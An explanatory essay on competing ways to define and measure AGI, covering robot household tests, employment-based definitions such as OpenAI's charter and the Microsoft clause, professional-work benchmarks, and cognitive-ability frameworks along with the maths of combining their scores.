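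Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports results for nine models in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. Unfinished attempts could also earn points, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

Scores varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. They had particular trouble grasping things. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a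 fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been warned.

A specialized robot model might have loaded more dishes but understood less about the task. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found this split in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialized models from companies such as Physical Intelligence. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialized models had the opposite strengths. Another model might have come first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks, so the ranking depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the models.

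The software between the model and the robot can matter as much. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra or a related Astra model controlled real robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Part of its apparent clumsiness was time spent waiting between commands. Robocurve then changed the software so that the model could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost of running it fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

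Simulations are limited too, because they contain only the difficulties that someone thought to include. Understanding Robots gives the example of a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one unusually rough carpet, so the company bought a lot of carpets.

### Has any machine passed?

Rivière and Denain included IKEA assembly among their industrial tasks, in a form fairly faithful to the IKEA test. The robot must build something comparable to a NORDKISA dressing table without having trained on that product. It can take no more than four times as long as an average person, and the furniture must be sturdy enough for normal use. They rated the task "early research stage", the lowest level on their scale.

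The closest demonstration they found was a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, that holds wooden planks in position while a human drives all the screws. It can handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles attached. The Singapore robot had completed much more of an assembly eight years earlier, but only of the chair it was programmed to build. None of the later experiments described here comes close to a pass either. GPT-6 Astra can often detect from a photograph that a panel is the wrong way round, but none of these experiments connected it to a robot that could take the panel off and turn it.

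The coffee test looks at least as distant. Rivière and Denain did not rate coffee-making, but they found that, apart from the dishwasher, robots had hardly used kitchen appliances beyond simple actions such as closing a microwave. The robot would also have to find the coffee. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 접시 가져다달라 했더니 냉장고부터 연 이유* describes a study in which researchers from Bar-Ilan University and Tufts University asked people where they kept things in their kitchens, then asked AI models to pick the right drawer or cupboard from photographs. GPT-4o was right 8% of the time, barely better than the 6% expected from random guessing. A method that first turned the photograph into a written description of each cupboard reached 23%.

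The three people who took the same test scored only 27%, 36% and 38%, so people in a strange kitchen usually guess wrong too. They then open another cupboard or ask. The coffee test allows a robot to do both, so it can still pass after a poor first guess if it can open a dozen unfamiliar doors without breaking anything.

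## Is a system an AGI when it can do most paid jobs?

A machine that could do the whole job of a housekeeper, a paralegal, or a roofer's helper would leave much less doubt about its generality than one that could only make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a machine that could do all three would leave even less. Several well-known definitions of AGI therefore refer to paid work. Anyone who uses one has to decide which work counts, how to add it up, and whether a machine must actually replace people or only be capable of replacing them.

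### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with his employment test. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his reasoning that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including their jobs. Conversation is only one of those things. The employment test also lets researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably.

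Nilsson illustrated this with 22 jobs from an American employment listing, including receptionist, dishwasher, small engine repairer, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. The training they require ranges from almost none to years. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

As Nilsson first worded the test, a thousand separate machines could pass it, each built for one job, which he didn't want. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his argument for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with few built-in abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs, much as a new employee does.

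MIRI notes that he also changed the test from whether machines perform human jobs to whether they could. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did, and a machine shouldn't lose marks for not doing jobs that no longer exist.

### OpenAI's definition, word by word

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison found the same wording in archived copies going back to at least March 2019 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Nearly every word of this definition is open to interpretation.

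A system isn't *highly autonomous* if it needs an accountant to divide the accounts into small steps and check every figure. But human accountants aren't fully autonomous either, since they have managers and ask clients about missing receipts. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision is acceptable, but a sensible standard would be the amount that a person in the same job gets.

*Outperform* is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". The charter doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or the best in the field, or how to weigh quality against speed and cost. A machine translator that finishes a book in a minute but makes slightly more mistakes than a professional outperforms the professional only for some customers.

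*Economically valuable work* includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so on a plain reading the household robots' trouble with dishes counts against any claim to AGI. The phrase may also include unpaid work. Looking after a toddler is valuable whoever does it, but only a nanny's hours appear in wage statistics, so a tester who relies on them will leave out the work parents do.

The charter's plural *systems* could mean one model or many specialized ones. Nilsson preferred a single educable system, but the charter includes no such preference.

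People who know the field well have disagreed about whether the same model meets this definition. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 did. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it didn't, because it couldn't do some useful thinking work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly, so they did badly on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at single tasks.

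### Most of what?

*Most* presumably means more than half, but whether a system qualifies depends on what one counts. Suppose a town has ten people who each work 40 hours a week, and a machine that outperforms them at some of their tasks.

| Job | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks in the job | Tasks the machine does better | Weekly hours those tasks take each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 2 | $80 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
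| Accountant | 1 | $60 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Nurse | 3 | $40 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Cleaner | 4 | $20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The machine handles the nurses' paperwork and phone calls. Everything else the nurses do is physical, and so is all of the cleaning. Here is the machine's share of the town's work:

| What one counts | All work | Physical work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 23 of 34 (68%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
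| Whole jobs, by worker | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Hours | 140 of 400 (35%) | 140 of 150 (93%) |
| Wages | $9,400 of $16,800 (56%) | $9,400 of $10,000 (94%) |

The machine is an AGI if we measure the share of tasks or wages it covers, but not if we measure the share of jobs or hours. Its share of wages is high because developers earn four times as much as cleaners. It covers fewer jobs because one task it can't do is enough to keep an accountant employed. If we leave out the town's physical work, the machine qualifies by all four measures.

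The count by tasks is the easiest to manipulate. Splitting the cleaners' four tasks into twenty, with separate entries for mopping the hall and mopping the stairs, would lower the machine's share from 68% to 46% without any change in the machine or the cleaning.

If the test measures the share of total wages paid for work the machine can do, the machine's score will fall as it replaces people. Once it writes software for almost nothing, nobody will pay a developer $80 an hour to do the same work, so software will make up a smaller share of wages. To avoid this, a tester would have to fix the list of jobs and their wages at a date before the machine arrived.

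### Testing a remote worker

Many people who define AGI by work avoid the problem of robots by considering only work that someone could do from home on a computer. The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test of this kind, the *Turing-AGI test*, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For example, the subject might train as a call center operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

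Ng kept the part of Turing's test that he thought worked, letting judges probe whatever they like. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly, and each set covers only a small part of intelligence. In Ng's test, neither the AI nor the human is told the task beforehand. The training period matters just as much, because a fixed benchmark usually gives the model all its instructions at once and then grades the result. A model with extensive knowledge that can't improve after a supervisor corrects it could do well on such a benchmark but badly in the call center.

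The freedom Ng gives the judges makes results hard to compare. A system that fails a week of tax preparation may still be a better worker than one that passes a week of call center work. Ng also doesn't say how many judges or kinds of work a system must face, and one successful week in a call center would be weak evidence that a system can do the other work people do remotely. This matters because Ng seems to treat a pass as sufficient for AGI as well as necessary. He argues that a real AGI would surely pass, but he also offers the test as a way to find out whether anyone has achieved AGI, and hopes teams will try to pass it so they can claim they have.

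### How well do AI systems do on paid projects?

Fixed benchmarks of professional work have the weaknesses that Ng describes, but they do have published scores. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest, covering 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a customer quote as a spreadsheet. Human experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

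*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with similar tests. It reports that GDPval tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, winning 60% of comparisons with professionals and tying 14%. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, won 50% and tied 21%. The standard model therefore did at least as well as professionals in 71% of comparisons, but if "outperform" means winning, it did not outperform them in most.

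Newer models would probably score higher, but the scores available for them don't show how often they match a human. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which, as Brand and Burnham explain, an AI judge rates models by comparing them with each other. Claude Opus 4.8 led this ranking in June 2026 with a rating of 1890.

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much remote work AI can automate, using projects that real clients had already paid for. Freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied the original brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, there are 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600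 each. They took the freelancers an average of 29 hours. Human evaluators judge each result as a reasonable client would, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

At launch, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results from less than eight months later:

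| Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.2% |

(The Decoder gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%.) These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or the other models released later in 2026.

Some of the increase comes from a better harness. Early runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. In the newer runs, each agent got up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized its work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The newer figures are probably a better guide to what the models can do, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves improved.

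In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham explain the gap by pointing to the Index's longer projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video, since the Index mostly consists of jobs like product animation and interior design. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

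The failures also show why a tester needs to inspect the work closely. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. An evaluator would notice this only by opening the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had automated 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but not to measure how close the models were to professional quality.

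Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a more recent benchmark that includes the newer models, has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. All are long professional workflows with outcomes that testers can verify. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The gap between Gemini and Astra is only four tasks, so the order means little. The best systems complete a bit less than half of these tasks, but the requirement for verifiable outcomes excludes a lot of paid work, such as most of what a marriage counselor does.

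Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with a complete brief and the AI gets one attempt. Real clients change their minds, leave out something important, or ask for a version their boss will like. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it. A system that needs so much delegating and checking might outperform humans at most tasks and still not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's definition requires.

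### The $100 billion definition

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the wording of OpenAI's charter was no longer precise enough.

Willison recounts how the companies tried to settle this by tying AGI to profit. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* points out that this is slightly more than Apple earned in 2024.

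The figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from any measure of human performance. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow system that places advertisements extremely well, or it might build a machine that can do every job in the country, give it away, and earn nothing. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to collect the money first, but it's hard to see how anyone would prove that ability without selling something.

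In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end the revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those rights would expire in 2030 in any case. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. The announcement did not explain what evidence the panel would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

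None of the terms that Microsoft (2026) published two months later, in April, depends on whether anyone has built an AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

### Ability and adoption

The profit figure is an extreme case, but any definition based on economic results has the same problem, because those results also depend on prices, laws and customers. A court may insist on a licensed lawyer even if a machine writes better briefs, and a patient may want to hear bad news from a person.

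Employment figures can understate or overstate how much of a job machines can do. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but they made branches cheaper to run. According to The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, banks then opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time counting bills. A supermarket with self-checkout can employ fewer cashiers without a machine that does a cashier's job, because the customers do the scanning.

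Foresight Institute uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people might keep their jobs even if machines could do all of them better. Suppose a machine is a hundred times better than people at designing drugs and twice as good at bookkeeping. As long as there aren't enough machines to do everything, it makes sense to use them to design drugs and leave the bookkeeping to people. There could therefore still be full employment years after machines passed Nilsson's test.

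Nilsson's own reply was to test whether machines can do the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them that way. Testers can do this before deployment by giving a system real work under realistic conditions, as the Remote Labor Index does in a limited way. Such a test separates ability from law and custom fairly well, since nobody needs a license to take part. It also partly separates ability from price. The Center for AI Safety limited Fable 5 to $150 per project, well below the $600 that clients had paid on average, so its failures were usually due to the quality of its work.

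The answer depends on how realistic the test is. MIRI's suggestion of a vocational exam for each job is convenient, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that such exams were designed to tell humans apart and can give misleading results for AI. An examiner doesn't check whether a trainee lawyer can remember a client from last week, because nearly every trainee can. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* used 13 practical tasks from six occupations instead. Experts judged how AI and robots would perform on them, so the study was closer to a forecast than a trial.

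Some abilities only show over months of work. A hotel manager has to keep good staff through a bad winter and notice when a supplier's quality declines, and Ng's test would end before either came up. A longer trial could cover this, but a trial with real guests and staff is hardly different from deployment. Testing a system is therefore easiest to distinguish from employing it when the work is short and self-contained, which is where AI systems already do best.

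How much this matters depends partly on how long adoption takes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect labor gradually, over several decades or more. If they are right, someone who waits for economic results could recognize an AGI a generation later than someone who tests for it. But Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years inside the AI industry, where regulation is light and companies are already trying to automate their own research.

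Cotra deliberately chose a milestone that depends on deployment. Her "self-sufficient AI population" is a set of AI systems, plus the robots, chip factories and power plants they need, that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. A model that could run a power plant does not count while people still run all the plants. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, so it matters to her who actually operates the power grid.

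## How is breadth across many abilities measured?

A job trial can show that a system fails as an accountant without showing why. The system may reason badly, forget what the client asked for, or misread a scanned receipt. Some researchers therefore define AGI by testing such abilities separately and comparing each result with people's. They have to decide which abilities to include, which people to compare the system with, and whether to combine the results into one number.

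### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale of this kind is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system separately on performance (how well it does a task compared with humans) and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", and compares the scale to the numbered levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

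*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the thresholds. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. By about 2024, general systems had reached only the level below these, "emerging" AGI. DeepMind's AlphaGo performs at the virtuoso level, but only at Go.

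The scale covers only non-physical tasks, so trouble with dishes wouldn't lower a robot's level. The tasks include learning new skills, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) notes, so a large stock of knowledge isn't enough. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the scale doesn't require autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade separately.

A system's level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks, but only 10% of them on the other 40. It qualifies as an expert AGI if 60% is enough, but not even as a competent one if a tester requires 80%. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, so a tester could also change the result by choosing different ones.

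Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has five grades of performance above "no AI" but treats generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The 2024 paper on specialized generalists had already adapted the scale by adding a "broad" category between "narrow" and "general".

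Another criticism, made in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the scale doesn't fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels. For example, the skilled adults in a test of Korean translation could be everyone who speaks both languages or only professional translators, and a system might rank as an expert against the first group but not the second. The paper also points out that Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, wrote the scale and set no formal procedure for revising it.

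### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind researchers addressed some of these problems in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a list of abilities, a procedure for testing them, and a specific group of people for comparison. The list has ten *faculties*, which they drew from psychology and neuroscience:

| Faculty | An ability it includes |
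|---|---|
| Perception | Understanding what happens in a video |
| Generation | Producing speech, text or movements |
| Attention | Ignoring irrelevant information |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the store |
| Reasoning | Finding the best explanation for a set of observations |
| Metacognition | Judging how likely one's own answer is to be right |
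| Executive functions | Planning, or suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Predicting how objects will behave when they fall or collide |
| Social cognition | Working out what another person believes |

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other faculties. Generation includes motor control, such as controlling a robot, so this list doesn't exclude physical skill as clearly as the 2023 scale does.

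The procedure begins with a wide range of tasks. Some should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer. The testers keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.

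A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults who have at least finished high school or the equivalent. Equal access to tools matters because a system that can search the internet during a history quiz is showing its ability to search, not its memory.

Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentiles form its *cognitive profile*. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

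Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is much harder than performing like a typical person. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one.

In other respects the new standard is easier than the old one. Few high-school graduates in the United States can translate Korean, so a system could translate it very badly and still beat the median American. Levels of AGI would compare the same system with people who can translate Korean.

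A profile still requires testers to combine scores, because each faculty covers many abilities. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events and forgetting outdated information. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task results or using a statistical model that estimates a system's ability from its pattern of answers. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

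Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and score no real ones. They think existing tests are too weak, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition on Kaggle, a data science contest website, to design tests for five of the abilities.

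### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors first published in October 2025, gives scores for real models. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility (range of abilities) and proficiency (how good they are at each) of a well-educated adult.

The list of abilities comes from the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory*, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, then vocabulary and history probably belong in the same group. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Most major IQ tests now follow it, at least implicitly, though some psychologists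 dispute parts of it.

*A Definition of AGI* adapts this into ten domains worth 10% each, so a perfect score is 100%. It divides each domain into narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. These are the scores in the revised version of the paper:

| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
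| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
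| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that can't fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained the most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero in storing long-term memories. Those tests check whether a system can learn something and remember it later, such as the ending of a story from yesterday or a format that a colleague asked for last week. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the result to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every new conversation.

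Memory retrieval is a separate domain because a model can know a lot from its training without being able to add to that knowledge. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas quickly, but none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. One question that tests for made-up facts is what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there.

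In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models may well score above GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning, since they are much better at finding mistakes in photographs of furniture. But that task doesn't test whether they can remember last week's conversation, so any estimate of their total scores would be a guess.

These scores are harder to compare than benchmark scores because the paper provides task descriptions and examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model by hand and use better tests as they become available, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. But the paper acknowledges that two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

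A score of 100% represents a "well-educated adult" who has mastered every domain, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would miss both the sample question on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how many well-educated adults would score 100%.

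### Why the rule for combining scores matters

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in mathematics can offset a zero in long-term memory. The paper warns that the total could be misleading, as with a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for storing memories, and recommends reporting the whole profile of scores.

One alternative is the *geometric mean*. For ten domains, this means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, a single complete failure reduces the whole result to zero. The *harmonic mean*, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, is even harder on low scores. The harshest rule simply uses the lowest score. Here is what happens to a system that scores 100% in nine domains:

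| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes as the tenth ability disappears, while the other rules produce a much lower score. The lower score seems right if all the other abilities need the missing one. An accountant who forgets every client overnight, for example, has lost far more than a tenth of their ability to do the job. If the missing ability is musical judgment, the arithmetic mean is more reasonable.

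Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule. All these means belong to one family, with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages them. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (His figure of 58% differs slightly from the 57% in the revised paper.)

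The 24% looks more precise than it is. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati reports 16%. He replaced each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from becoming zero, and the result depends on the size of that number. In the example with nine perfect domains, replacing the zero with a millionth of a full score gives a geometric mean of 25%, while replacing it with a thousandth gives 50%. Nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to choose between the two replacements.

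Stricter rules are also very sensitive to how people divide up the abilities. GPT-5 scores 0% in memory storage and 40% in memory retrieval. If the two were a single domain, it would score 20% there, and its geometric mean, calculated without replacing zeros, would rise from 0% to 54%. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

Fourati argues that his score is more realistic because it resembles some results on hard benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different reasoning test. But 20% on a set of puzzles needn't mean 20% of general intelligence, and he used a different benchmark for each model. When he applied his method to 17 public benchmarks instead of the ten domains, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None of those benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next. Fourati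 warns that a combined score covers only the abilities tested, so the 67% doesn't mean Gemini was two-thirds of the way to AGI.

Under the Hendrycks definition, though, the choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because the pass mark is 100% and a system can reach that only by scoring 100% in every domain. The choice matters when people use the total to measure progress or propose a lower pass mark, such as 95%.

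### Are the weights arbitrary?

Equal weights for the ten domains are easy to understand, but they produce some odd weights for the individual abilities within them. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly. Someone who wanted an AI to run a project would probably give planning more weight.

Small, defensible changes in the weights can change the total a lot. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning each counted double, but 49% if the three memory domains and vision counted double instead.

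Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. That makes some sense for a test of general ability, since weighting economically useful skills more heavily would make it more like a job test. Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so its overall score is higher as long as at least one of those seven has a weight above zero.

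Choosing which domains to test is also a way of weighting abilities. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed 10% of the score, and GPT-5 lost seven points there. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty and would report it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They do count social cognition as a faculty, while *A Definition of AGI* gives 2% to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, and includes other social skills within domains such as vision. Both groups started from research on human cognition, but their lists would penalize different weaknesses.

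### Do human tests work on machines?

A machine's abilities aren't necessarily correlated the way a person's are, so a high IQ test score is much weaker evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a person.

Even a simple test can measure something different in a machine than in a person. GPT-4 got no points for recognizing letters and decoding words, which schoolchildren can do. It received text in chunks called *tokens*, which often contain several letters, so it didn't receive each letter separately as a reader does. GPT-4 could still summarize a newspaper article, whereas a child who failed the same test might need help with reading.

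Hendrycks and his co-authors partly address this by testing each narrow ability directly, rather than inferring a model's memory from its vocabulary. If a model can't recall yesterday's meeting, that is a real limitation, even if the cause is nothing like human amnesia. They also advise testers to rephrase questions, in case a model memorized the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and expect that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines.

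Low scores on these tests can show that a system lacks an ability people have. It is less clear what high scores would predict about how well the system would do as, say, a hotel manager, because the evidence that these tests predict performance comes from humans. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to real-world performance, and that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

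### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that better tests or weights would solve the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject the idea that we can rank all minds on a single line, with narrow AI at the bottom, humans above it and superintelligence at the top. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work, which describes "savant" systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

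Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Some systems have more of this ability than others, but there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each one counts. They argue that if one formula for measuring intelligence gives a machine a score of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

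In their view, using humans as the standard doesn't solve this, because humans are specialized too. We are good at learning languages, but we have small working memories and are slow at arithmetic. We can't sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. A dolphin that judged our intelligence by how we perform in the sea would make the same mistake as a person who criticizes a chess program for being unable to drive.

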